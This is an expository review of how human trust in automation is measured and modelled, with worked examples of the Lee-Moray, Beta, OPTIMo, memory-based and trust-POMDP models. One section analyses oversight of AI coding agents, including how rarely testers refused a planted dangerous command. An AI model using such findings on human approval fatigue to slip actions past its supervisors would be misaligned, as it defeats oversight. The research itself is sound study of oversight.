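Reliance and compliance can differ in the same operator. An operator who has heard a hundred false alarms may ignore the next alarm (low compliance) but still assume that all is well while the alarm is silent (high reliance). A single figure for how much she uses the alarm would combine these opposite responses.

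Workload affects most of the measures. A busy operator may leave a machine running because she has no time to take over, and one with too little to do may check its work to pass the time. Risk also affects them, because people tend to do more themselves when a mistake would be serious. An operator may intervene more on a dangerous day even though her trust in the machine hasn't changed.

Self-confidence is the main alternative to trust as an explanation for why people delegate tasks to a machine. Lee and Moray therefore asked operators about both, on the theory that people hand over a task when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in themselves. Suppose two operators both rate their trust at 60 out of 100, but one rates her own ability at 50 and the other rates hers at 80. On this theory, the first will use the machine and the second will not. Anyone who looked only at their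 choices would wrongly conclude that the second operator trusts the machine less.

A simpler problem with compliance is that people often agree with a machine by coincidence. If a person working alone is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no task, a machine is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will give the same answer in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases, even if the person never looks at the machine's answer. Some researchers therefore have people answer before they see the advice, and count only the cases where that first answer differs from the advice. This measures the advice's influence better, but forming an opinion first may change how people use the advice.

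Response times are the hardest to interpret, because a slow response can suggest either high or low trust. A driver who trusts her car may react slowly when it fails because she was not expecting to take over, while someone who trusts a recommendation may accept it quickly because she sees no need to think about it. Kohn and colleagues report mixed evidence on reaction times and advise researchers to combine any behavioural measure with a questionnaire.

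### A driving study where the measures disagreed

Kohn and colleagues say that questionnaire and behavioural measures of trust are correlated, and that both respond to changes in a system's reliability, but don't match closely. Researchers who use both therefore have to decide what to do when they give different results.

Petkac and colleagues report a disagreement of this kind. They analysed videos of 25 people who had used an automated driving system in a simulator. The system behaved identically for everyone, but the instructions differed. The researchers told the "active" group to keep their hands on the wheel, a foot over the brake and their attention on the road. They told the "passive" group that the simulator would handle everything but that they should be ready to take over if prompted.

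Each participant experienced eight near-collisions at junctions and motorway merges, while an experimenter drove the other car. The researchers recorded the participant's hand position at five moments, from 1.5 seconds before the collision alert to half a second after it. They scored it from 1 (both hands resting away from the wheel) to 5 (at least one hand at the top), following an earlier study in which drivers who reported less trust held the wheel higher. Participants also filled in the Jian checklist and Chancey's scale before and after the drives.

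| | Active group | Passive group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand position (higher = less trust) | 3.60 | 2.45 | Significant (p = 0.007) |
| Jian checklist (higher = more trust) | 3.56 | 3.70 | Not significant |
| Chancey scale (higher = more trust) | 6.88 | 8.53 | Not significant (p = 0.19) |

Petkac and colleagues conclude that behaviour may reveal aspects of trust that questionnaires miss. They suggest, but did not test, that drivers' memories of how much they had trusted the car may have faded by the time they answered the questionnaire.

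A simpler explanation is that the researchers had told the active group to keep their hands on the wheel, so it would have scored higher on hand position even if everyone trusted the car equally. Petkac and colleagues acknowledge that obedience to instructions may have affected the results, but they discuss this only for the passive group.

It is also unclear whether the measures disagreed. The active group scored lower on both questionnaires, as their hand positions would suggest. With only 25 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference in the scores.

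Other results give little support to hand position as a measure of trust. Drivers raised their hands slightly as the collision approached, but timing explained only about 0.06% of the variation. Hand position was also unrelated to almost all the questionnaire scores. In the one exception, passive drivers who reported *more* distrust tended to hold their hands *lower*, the opposite of what a measure of trust should show. That may be chance, given how many correlations the researchers tested. The study better supports the conclusion that instructions can change behaviour without much change in reported trust.

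### Scoring calibration

To score calibration, a researcher has to compare trust with how well the system performs.

The simplest score is the success rate a person expects from the system minus its actual success rate. If the office worker thinks the invoice program gets 95% of invoices right and the true figure is 80%, the gap is +15 percentage points, which is overtrust. A negative gap is undertrust. The score works only if both figures are success rates, so the researcher should ask, for example, "How many of the next 100 invoices will it file correctly?" Averaging the gaps over a group can mislead, because if half the staff are 20 points too high and half are 20 points too low, the average is zero even though nobody is well calibrated. Averaging the size of each gap, without its sign, avoids this.

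On their nine-item questionnaire, which people answer from 1 to 5, Beltrão and colleagues label an average of 2.30 or less as undertrust and 3.61 or more as overtrust. These proposed cut-offs do not depend on the system's success rate, and Beltrão and colleagues describe them as only a starting point for interpretation.

Researchers can score people's decisions instead of their beliefs. If they know which advice was wrong, they can calculate how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Both rates can be high even when average trust looks perfect.

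Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. Three people all believe that it is right 60% of the time, and all accept 60 pieces of advice. Their signed gap is zero, and their acceptance rate matches the system's reliability exactly. But they accept different advice:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Share of right advice rejected | Share of wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
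|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can tell good from bad | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Chooses at random | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 40% | 60% | 52 |
| Wrong advice sounds better | 30 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 50% | 75% | 40 |

(A correct decision here means accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice.)

To see why this happens, let p be the system's reliability, u the share of right advice that a person rejects and o the share of wrong advice that she accepts. Her acceptance rate is

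p(1 − u) + (1 − p)o

This equals p when pu = (1 − p)o, that is, when she rejects as many right answers as she accepts wrong ones. The two kinds of mistake then cancel out in the average, however many there are.

The person who chooses at random would make 60 correct decisions instead of 52 if she accepted all the advice. But her rate of accepting wrong advice would rise from 60% to 100%, which looks like severe overtrust. A high rate of accepting wrong advice can therefore mean either that someone trusts the system too much or that she has no way to spot its mistakes. Researchers can't tell which without knowing what she could have noticed.

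### Approvals and interruptions in AI agents

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know which advice was wrong, but software companies can record what their users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, its AI agent for programming. During the period covered, late 2025 to early 2026, the agent asked for permission by default before each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users could also let it act without asking (automatic approval) and could interrupt it while it worked.

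People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of the agent's turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users, so the rise in automatic approval alone is not clear evidence of growing trust and less supervision.

Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so she rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run without approving each action, but she may supervise just as much, because she watches and steps in when something goes wrong.

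The figures fit this explanation but do not establish it. Once a user turns on automatic approval, interrupting is her main remaining way to stop the agent, so interruptions could rise even if she pays less attention. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that some may only be changing a default setting they never liked. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

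Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of distrust. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify the reasons, so these shares are approximate. When a user does not interrupt, the records don't show whether the user was watching.

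Users who approve each action by hand may also provide little supervision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A 97% approval rate could be sensible, since most commands are harmless. But if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a user with that approval rate could have stopped all of the dangerous commands or none of them.

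To find out how well people check requests, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers and replace one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published this study to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people check badly. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. Even so, the planted command showed how often people accepted a request they should have refused, which the approval rate could not show. The decline over a session also suggests that fatigue or habit affects approval, since the testers had no obvious reason to trust the agent three times as much after 50 requests.

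### Is calibrated trust only reliance under another name?

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that researchers define calibrated trust and appropriate reliance differently but measure them in largely the same way. Researchers typically vary how reliable an AI system is and count how often people follow it. Some, including Jones and colleagues, call the result trust, while others call it reliance.

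If the objection is right, many findings about trust are really findings about behaviour, and some explanations are circular. A researcher who infers high trust from people following the advice can't then use that trust to explain why they followed it.

One response is to study reliance alone, without measuring trust as an attitude. Benk and Sokol discuss work by Guo and colleagues (2024), who compare people's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who knows the payoffs and updates her beliefs correctly. This makes the standard for good reliance explicit, and following a wrong answer that a person had no way to detect would not count as an error. But even when this method shows that people relied too much on a system, it does not show that they trusted it too much.

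A better reply is to measure trust and reliance separately and see whether they differ. Carragher and colleagues did this in their face-matching study, where people overruled correct decisions by a system that they believed to be more accurate than themselves. If the researchers had counted only the overruled decisions, they might have blamed low trust, but the stated beliefs make that explanation much less likely. Trust measured in this way is distinct from reliance, because it can be used to predict reliance and the predictions can be wrong. The objection that trust is just another name for reliance still holds against studies that measured only behaviour and called it trust.

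Benk and Sokol also object that calibration scores assume someone knows which advice was right, a problem that separate measurements do not solve. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI system which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. It correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no trees for shelter, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. A researcher would record that she accepted correct advice. But length may have been the wrong thing to ask about, and turning back may have been better than taking either path.

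This is a minor problem for invoices or face matching, where people agree on the question and can check the answer. Advice about whether to change careers is much harder to score, because the adviser may alter what the person wants as well as what she does. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems but object to its use as a general standard for decisions made with AI.

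## Mathematical models of how trust rises and falls

A mathematical model of trust describes how each experience with a machine changes a person's trust in it, and often how that trust affects what the person does. A questionnaire records trust only when someone fills it in, but with a good enough model, researchers could estimate trust at other times from a record of the machine's successes and failures.

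### The orange juice plant

Lee and Moray built one of the first of these models from an experiment they published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice, and could leave the work to automatic controllers or do it by hand. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version of the plant, in which operators set the speed of two pumps and the level of a heater. They had to produce as much juice as possible without burning or recycling it, and the plant took time to respond to each change.

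In a 1992 study, participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days. Some faults passed quickly and others persisted, and Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that both kinds affected trust over several trials.

Lee and Moray first explained each rating by two things in the same trial: the plant's performance (output divided by input) and whether a fault had occurred. An equation like this has no memory, so it predicts that trust will return to normal as soon as the fault clears. They therefore added the previous trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the result as

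T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + noise

T(t) is trust on trial t, P is performance and F is the fault. The weights A₁ and A₂ set how strongly performance and faults affect trust, and φ₁ sets how much trust carries over from the previous trial.

Suppose that φ₁ is 0.5, close to the value Gao and Lee took from the earlier data, that φ₂ and φ₃ are zero for simplicity, and that a fault lowers trust by 2 points in the trial where it happens. After a single fault, trust is 2 points below normal, then 1, then 0.5 on successive trials. If the fault continues, the drop grows from 2 points to 3, then 3.5, and levels off at 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4. Once someone repairs the plant, trust recovers as quickly as it fell, closing half the remaining gap on each trial.

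Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model doesn't explain why trust should be a weighted sum of these things. They also think it may apply only to this experiment, because anyone who used it elsewhere would have to redefine performance and faults. Output divided by input is a sensible measure of performance for a juice plant, but a car has no obvious equivalent.

### Separate rates for success and failure

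The equation makes trust as easy to regain as to lose, which many researchers doubt. The simplest way to change this is to use one rate after a success and another after a failure. With trust on a scale from 0 to 1:

after a success, T(next) = T + u(1 − T)

after a failure, T(next) = T − dT

In one simple model, trust is a number from 0 to 1. Each success by the automated system raises trust by a fraction u of the gap between its current value and 1, and each failure lowers it by a fraction d of its current value. If u = 0.1 and d = 0.3, trust of 0.8 rises to 0.82 after a success or falls to 0.56 after a failure.

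These rates also determine where trust settles. If the machine succeeds with probability p, rises and falls balance on average when pu(1 − T) = (1 − p)dT, which gives

T = pu / (pu + (1 − p)d)

For a machine that succeeds 90% of the time, this is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.03) = 0.75. If trust is meant to be an expected success rate, someone with these rates will undertrust the machine by 15 percentage points on average, however long she uses it.

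Akash and colleagues use a different linear model, in which a person's trust depends on the latest experience (E), a weighted average of past trust (C), and a fixed expectation that the person brings to the machine (X).

T(n+1) − T(n) = a[E(n) − T(n)] + b[C(n) − T(n)] + c[X − T(n)]

With the fixed expectation, two people who see the same successes and failures can settle at different levels of trust. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the model needs people to report their trust, so it can't estimate trust from behaviour alone.

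### The Beta model

Guo and Yang's model, in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), keeps a running total of good experiences, α, and another of bad ones, β. A success adds a weight wₛ to α and a failure adds a weight w_f to β. The two totals define a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers from 0 to 1, and the model's estimate of trust is the average of that distribution:

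T = α / (α + β)

Suppose a person starts with α = 2 and β = 2, each success counts 1 and each failure counts 3.

| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After 8 successes | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| After 1 failure | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| After 15 more successes | 25 | 5 | 0.83 |
| After another failure | 25 | 8 | 0.76 |

One failure undoes half the trust gained from eight successes, and it takes fifteen more successes to bring trust back to 0.83. Trust is at 0.83 when α is five times β. A failure adds 3 to β, so successes must add 15 to α to restore that ratio.

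The second failure lowers trust by only 0.08, compared with 0.17 for the first, because the totals are larger by then. In the linear model, a failure at a given level of trust always lowers it by the same amount. The Beta model's main attraction is that trust settles down as a person gains experience, as Guo and Yang wanted. However, the second failure still takes fifteen successes to undo, because each success now adds less as well.

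In the long run, the Beta model settles at the same level as the linear one if the ratio of the weights is the same, so trust in a machine that succeeds 90% of the time again approaches 0.75. This can keep people from using good machines. The invoice program discussed earlier was worth using if it was right more than 90% of the time. If the office worker treats her trust as a success rate, she will settle on using a program only if it is right more than about 96% of the time (27 in 28). The break-even figure already includes the damage an error does, so she counts that damage twice by giving failures extra weight.

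*TIP* (2023) applies the Beta model to teams of several people and several robots. When a team member hears a colleague's level of trust in a robot, she compares it with her own and adjusts her totals. The model assumes that people report their trust truthfully and as a single number, which seems more realistic in a small cooperative team than in an office where someone has a stake in the software.

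### Inferring trust from interventions

The Beta model calculates trust from what the machine does. OPTIMo (the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), which Xu and Dudek published in 2015, also uses what the person does. It treats trust as a hidden variable, which researchers must infer from its effects. Xu and Dudek designed it for someone who supervises a robot and occasionally steps in to help.

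At each moment, OPTIMo first predicts trust from the robot's performance, p:

T(k) = T(k−1) + w₀ + w₁p(k) + w₂[p(k) − p(k−1)] + noise

OPTIMo then corrects the prediction using whatever evidence is available. Interventions are the main evidence, and their probability depends on the level of trust, any recent change in trust, and whether the task has just changed. The model includes task changes because a supervisor may step in at the start of a new task simply to give the robot new instructions, which is not a sign of distrust. OPTIMo can also use occasional trust ratings, or reports that trust has gone up or down, but it allows for errors in both.

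As a simplified example of the correction, suppose a supervisor's trust is either 0.8 or 0.4 with equal probability, so the best estimate is 0.6. She intervenes 10% of the time when her trust is high and 40% of the time when it is low. If she intervenes, the probability that her trust is high falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20%, and the estimate falls to 0.48. If she doesn't, the probability rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, and the estimate rises only to 0.64. An intervention changes the estimate more because it is less likely than no intervention.

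The model's estimate of trust depends on the two intervention rates, which researchers have to learn from data. Since people also intervene more when the stakes are high, the model will underestimate trust in those situations. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that neither OPTIMo nor the experiment that Xu and Dudek used to test it took risk into account, but they think weights for risk and difficulty could be added. Other models use bodily signals as evidence. A related model with linear updates and Gaussian noise lets a robot consider the user's trust when choosing its actions.

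### Memory-based models

In another family of models, a person remembers individual experiences with the machine rather than storing a level of trust. What she expects of the machine depends on which experiences come to mind when she has to decide. These models use ACT-R, a general theory of human thinking that includes equations for how memories fade.

Dong, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Adaptive Trust Management for Human-Automation Teaming*, describe a model of this kind for metro dispatchers who get advice from an automated system. The strength (or "activation") of a memory is

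A = log(Σ t⁻⁰·⁵) + noise

where t is the time since each occasion on which the experience occurred. Leaving out the noise, an experience from one step ago has a weight of 1, one from four steps ago has a weight of 1/2, and one from 16 steps ago has a weight of 1/4. The model averages the outcomes of past decisions using these weights, and does this separately for following the advice and for ignoring it. It then predicts that the dispatcher will do whichever has the better average.

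Memories from similar situations also get more weight. With the settings Dong and colleagues chose, an experience that differs completely from the present case in one respect gets e⁻¹, or about 37%, of the weight it would otherwise have. A driver who had seen her car fail in roadworks would recall the failure more readily in roadworks than on a clear motorway, whereas the earlier models would lower her trust equally in both.

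Dong and colleagues had not yet tested their model on people. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) compared a similar model with human behaviour in a task where people searched for targets through a drone's interface with the help of an automated assistant. The model matched people's decisions to rely on the assistant well, and its internal estimate of the assistant's reliability resembled people's ratings. The match is encouraging because researchers can take values such as the rate of forgetting from general memory research, which leaves less room to adjust the model to fit the trust data.

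### Do failures and early events weigh more?

Guo and Yang treat it as established that failures affect trust more than successes do, and there is evidence for this. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in a machine reduced operators' trust, even when it had no effect on the system's overall performance. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues for the claim that failures change trust about 1.5 times as much as successes. That figure needs checking against the original, because Kalluri gives the number of studies in the meta-analysis as 69 in one place and 142 in another.

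Trust can fall more after a failure than it rises after a success even when a person gives both equal weight. In the Beta model with both weights set to 1, someone with α = 10 and β = 2 has trust of 0.83. A success raises it by 0.013 and a failure lowers it by 0.064, five times as much, because the failure was less expected. To show that people give failures too much weight, researchers therefore have to estimate the weights from data, or compare successes and failures that were equally unexpected.

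Trust can rise overall even if each failure lowers it by more than each success raises it. In the worked example, trust was higher after eight successes and a failure than it was at the start. In Kalluri's simulated teams of people and robots, total gains in trust were also larger than total losses, even though each failure counted for more than a success. But no people took part, and the simulated robot that earned the most trust succeeded in only a third of its tasks, so this is weak evidence about real teams.

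The evidence that early events matter more than late ones is weaker still. To see what each model predicts, suppose a person sees eight successes and one failure, with the failure either first or last. The Beta and linear models start from trust of 0.5 and use the same weights and rates as before. The memory model has no starting level and recalls all nine experiences without noise.

| Model | Trust if the failure came first | Trust if it came last |
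|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Linear, separate rates | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Memory-based | 0.93 | 0.79 |

In these versions, none of the models gives an early failure more lasting weight than a late one. In the Beta model, the order of events doesn't affect final trust because the model only adds up totals. An early failure lowers trust more at the time than a late one does (from 0.50 to 0.29 when it comes first), but later successes make up for this. The other two models give recent events more weight.

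If first impressions do last, these models are missing something. An early failure may make a person give up on the machine, as with the abandoned invoice program, or she may interpret later events in light of the first. In an experiment with 300 trials, people's trust in a system declined even as the reliability of its recommendations rose from 50% to 100%. The early failures may have done lasting damage, or people may have started with more trust than 50% reliability warranted.

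### Types of truster

People may also differ in how they respond to failure. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, tested this with a linear model that uses separate values for good and bad stretches:

T(next) = A·T + B·P + G

P compares the machine's recent performance with its longer-run performance, and A, B and G can change when P changes sign. Each of the 51 participants supervised a group of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors in a square region 50 km across. Participants could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably. They also did subtraction problems when they had time. They reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and the simulation paused if they had not reported for 45 seconds.

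Williams and colleagues fitted the model to each person and grouped people by A, the share of trust that carries over from one step to the next. They described 59.2% as ambivalent, meaning their A was similar in good and bad stretches, 32.6% as pessimistic (quick to lose trust and slow to gain it), and 8.2% as optimistic (the reverse).

These percentages match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49 but don't match whole numbers of people out of 51, so the grouping seems to have left out two participants. The optimistic group had only four people, so its true share in a similar population could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

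The number of types was also partly the researchers' choice. K-means clustering, which they used, divides people into however many groups a researcher asks for, whether or not natural groups exist. Williams and colleagues stopped at three because a larger number produced groups containing only one person. People may vary along a continuum, with no clear boundary between an ambivalent truster and a pessimistic one.

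The labels can mislead too. The ambivalent group responds almost equally to good and bad stretches as measured by A, but not as measured by B, the direct response to performance. Its B is 24.2 in bad stretches and 8.9 in good ones, so these people also reacted more strongly to poor performance. In the pessimistic group, B is negative in both, which on its own would mean that better performance lowered trust. The other terms may offset this, but the negative values are a reason not to treat the fitted numbers as personality traits. The study gives stronger evidence that people differ in how their trust changes than that they fall into these three types.

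### When trust turns into reliance

All these models need a further step to predict what people do. Lee and Moray's second experiment, published in 1994, compared trust with self-confidence. Lee reports that a time-series model using trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. According to Gao and Lee, the operator's previous use of automatic control also mattered. In another experiment in Lee's thesis, the biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation, so including the biases was probably more than a way of making the equation fit.

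Gao and Lee turned this comparison into a model of switching. Trust and self-confidence each move gradually towards the operator's current beliefs about what the machine can do and what she can do herself. Her preference is the difference between them:

preference = trust − self-confidence

She switches to manual control when this falls below −θ, and back to automatic control when it rises above θ. Between the thresholds, she stays in her current mode.

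Suppose θ is 0.2 and an operator's self-confidence stays at 0.6. She is using the automation when her trust falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and she keeps using it because her trust is only 0.1 below her self-confidence. When her trust drops to 0.35, she takes over. If it then recovers to 0.7, she still works by hand, because she won't switch back until it passes 0.8. So with the same trust and self-confidence, she may or may not use the automation, depending on whether she was already using it.

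Gao and Lee tested the model on data from 24 people who had run the juice plant while faults of increasing size affected either automatic or manual control. The model explained 74% to 79% of the variance in how much people used the automation under four conditions. The fit depended heavily on the threshold θ. People tended to use one mode for a whole trial, but when θ was zero the simulated operators kept switching back and forth, and the fit in one condition dropped from 79% to 6%. When θ was so high that the simulated operators never switched, the fit was 4%.

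The gradual movement of trust mattered much less. When Gao and Lee let trust jump straight to the operator's current belief, the model still explained 77% of the variance in that condition. The thresholds and the gradual change in beliefs can apparently account for most of the delay in people's behaviour. Gao and Lee chose the parameters partly by searching for values that fitted these data, so the percentages measure how closely the model can match these results, not how well it would predict new ones.

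In Gao and Lee's model, the operator's belief about the machine's capability also depends on the information she receives. At each step when information is available, her belief closes a fixed share of the remaining gap to the machine's true capability. The plant had two versions, one with sounds that reflected its state and one with meaningless noise. Gao and Lee set the share at a half for the informative sounds and a tenth for the noise. After five steps, her belief would have closed 97% of the original gap with informative sounds, but only 41% with noise.

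An operator can find out what some machines can do only by using them. For these machines, the model moves her belief about the machine back towards her initial belief while she works by hand. She will eventually try the machine again if she started with a high opinion of it, but if her opinion was low she may never go back, even if an engineer has fixed the fault.

In two process-control experiments, *The dynamics of trust* found that trust affected how people allocated tasks in the same way for human partners as for automation, but less strongly. The comparison suggests that decisions about human colleagues depend more on things other than trust.

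### The hybrid driving model

A driver can have reasons to use automation that have little to do with how far she trusts it compared with herself. In December 2025, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, proposed a model with three changing quantities: trust (T), perceived risk (R) and mental workload (W). Each follows a simple linear rule. For trust, it is

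T(k+1) = aT(k) + bD(k) + c

where D is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The model is a hybrid because these three quantities change continuously, while the automation is either on or off. The driver uses it if her trust is above her personal threshold, or her perceived risk is below one, or her workload is above one. She may therefore let the car drive while she distrusts it, if she has too much else to do. Because the thresholds are personal, two drivers who give the same trust rating may also behave differently.

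Sixteen people aged 19 to 31 each took a continuous drive in a simulator, rating their trust, perceived risk and workload when the simulation paused at junctions. The automation never made a mistake, although the researchers didn't tell them this. Trust still tended to fall in construction zones, while perceived risk and workload tended to rise. The Beta model would have predicted steadily increasing trust because it doesn't account for road conditions. The driving model has no term for failures, so it can't predict how a driver would react to one.

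For 13 of the 16 drivers, the model was right more than 80% of the time about whether the automation was on, but this overstates its predictive ability. For three of those 13, none of the three quantities crossed its threshold, so the model predicted the same behaviour for the whole drive. It was right 89.8% of the time for one of these three drivers only because the driver spent about 90% of the drive in one mode.

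Jeevanandam and Jain also fitted the model to the first half of the drive and used it to predict the second half, for the seven drivers it had described best. Its predictions were more than 80% accurate for four of them and 67%, 41% and 36% accurate for the other three. For the driver at 41%, accuracy had been 91% when the model was fitted to the whole drive. That driver had reported no change in workload in the first half, so the model had no data on workload changes to draw on when workload changed in the second.

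### How well the models predict

Predicting a driver's trust in the second half of a drive is easier than predicting a stranger's, because the model already has data on that driver. Williams and colleagues also tested their model on the same people it was fitted to, using the first session to fit it and the second to test it. Models for the three groups had a lower worst-case error than one model for everyone. For the pessimists and optimists, they also did better than models fitted to each individual, probably because people behaved differently in the two sessions and the individual models were fitted too closely to the first. Williams and colleagues suggest that the groups could help to predict a new person's trust, but this would require first working out which group that person belonged to, which the study did not test.

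Guo and Yang's model comes closer to working for new people, because it starts from values typical of a population and adjusts them to each person. They tested it on data from 39 people who worked with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) gives the typical error as 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report that the model outperformed both Lee and Moray's equation and OPTIMo. But the model relies partly on the person's own earlier trust ratings. A useful model has to do better than simply predicting that the next rating will equal the last, which might also give a small error because trust often changes slowly.

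Guo and Yang acknowledge that their Beta model assumes the machine's ability stays the same. The model therefore adjusts slowly when that ability changes. Suppose a person has used a machine 100 times and it succeeded 90 times. With the weights used above, the Beta model estimates her trust at 0.74. An update then makes the machine worse, so that it succeeds in only 10 of the next 20 tasks. The model's estimate falls only to 0.62, because it gives every old success as much weight as a new one. The linear model's estimate would fall from 0.75 to about 0.26 on average over the same 20 tasks. If the machine kept succeeding half the time, both estimates would eventually settle at 0.25.

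Research would have to establish which model is closer to how people behave, and the answer may depend on whether they know about the update. Someone who reads that the software has changed may immediately discount her old experience, which neither model allows for. Gao and Lee's model was at least tested on data that included changing faults, but the operators in that data encountered them over a few days of practice in a single plant.

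Most of these models keep a single level of trust, which is a problem for assistants that do many different tasks. If a language model gives someone a bad answer about tax, the Beta model lowers her trust in its cooking advice by the same amount. Soh and colleagues found that experience carries over between tasks, but mostly between similar ones. Memory-based models could reproduce this because they weight experiences by similarity, though modellers would first have to decide how similar tax questions are to cooking questions. None of the experiments described here used an assistant of this kind.

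The models also need data on whether the machine succeeded. A drone's supervisor can see this immediately, but a person who asks for advice may never find out. When Jones and colleagues gave people no feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them at least as often as one that was always right. A model that counted the wrong answers as failures would predict falling trust, even though people may have counted many of them as successes. When users can't tell whether the advice was right, the model's input should be whether they believe the assistant succeeded, which researchers would also have to measure.

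## Why a system that may fail should sometimes lower trust

A machine that models its user's trust can take it into account when choosing what to do. Usually this means earning trust on easy jobs before trying a hard one. But if the machine will probably fail at a job and the user trusts it too much to step in, the user would be better off trusting it less.

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2020) studied this question with a robot arm that clears a table while a person watches. Their method, the trust-POMDP, estimates the person's trust from what they do and uses that estimate to plan the robot's next actions.

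### Three bottles, a can and a wine glass

The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time. The person sees which object it is reaching for and either lets it carry on or picks the object up herself. They score points as a team:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
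| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 0.75 |

A success by the robot scores more than an intervention by the person because it saves her effort. A dropped bottle loses nothing because she can pick it up again, but a dropped can spills and a dropped glass breaks.

Since stepping in is worth 0, the break-even success rate is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. This gives 0/(1 + 0) = 0 for a bottle, 4/(2 + 4) = 0.67 for the can and 9/(3 + 9) = 0.75 for the glass. She should let even a very clumsy robot try the bottles, but let it try the glass only if it succeeds more than three times in four.

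### How trust changes and when people step in

Trust, θ, runs from 1 to 7 in this model. After each object it changes to

θ(next) = αθ + β + noise

The "Gaussian" in the linear Gaussian model's name refers to its noise, which follows a normal distribution. The values of α and β depend on what has just happened, such as the robot picking up a bottle, the robot dropping the glass or the person taking the can. Suppose α = 0.6 and β = 0.4 after a failure. Ignoring the noise, trust of 6 would fall to 4, while trust of 2 would fall only to 1.6.

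To estimate the real values, Chen and colleagues collected usable data from 222 people who did the task online with videos of the robot. For each object, participants decided whether to step in, then answered Muir's four trust questions. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in another. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, with larger drops when trust was high. When participants stepped in, trust stayed about the same or fell slightly.

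Two more equations link trust to what the person does:

b = S(γθ + η)

P(let the robot try) = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

Here b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed with this object, and γ and η are numbers the researchers estimate separately for each object. The function S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when x is 0 and approaches 100% as x grows.

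Suppose γ = 0.5 and η = −1 for the glass. A person whose trust is 6 believes the robot will succeed with probability 0.88. Letting it try seems worth about 0.88 × 3 − 0.12 × 9 = 1.6 points to her, so she lets it try 83% of the time. If her trust is 3, she believes it will succeed with probability 0.62, an attempt seems worth about −1.5 points, and she lets it try only 18% of the time.

The formula seems less suited to bottles, where it probably predicts too many interventions. It predicts that a person who is certain the robot will succeed would still step in 27% of the time, and one who is certain it will fail would step in half the time. But Chen and colleagues found that participants let the robot take the bottles even when they trusted it little.

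### Inferring trust and planning around it

The robot can't observe θ, so it keeps a probability for each level from 1 to 7 and updates these whenever the person makes a decision. Suppose her trust is equally likely to be 6 or 3, and the values of γ and η above apply to every object. If she lets the robot take a bottle, the probability that her trust is 6 rises only from 50% to 52%, because someone with little trust would probably do the same. It rises to 64% if she lets the robot take the can, and to 82% if she lets it take the glass. Her decisions about risky objects reveal more about her trust, but the robot may break the glass if it uses the glass to test her.

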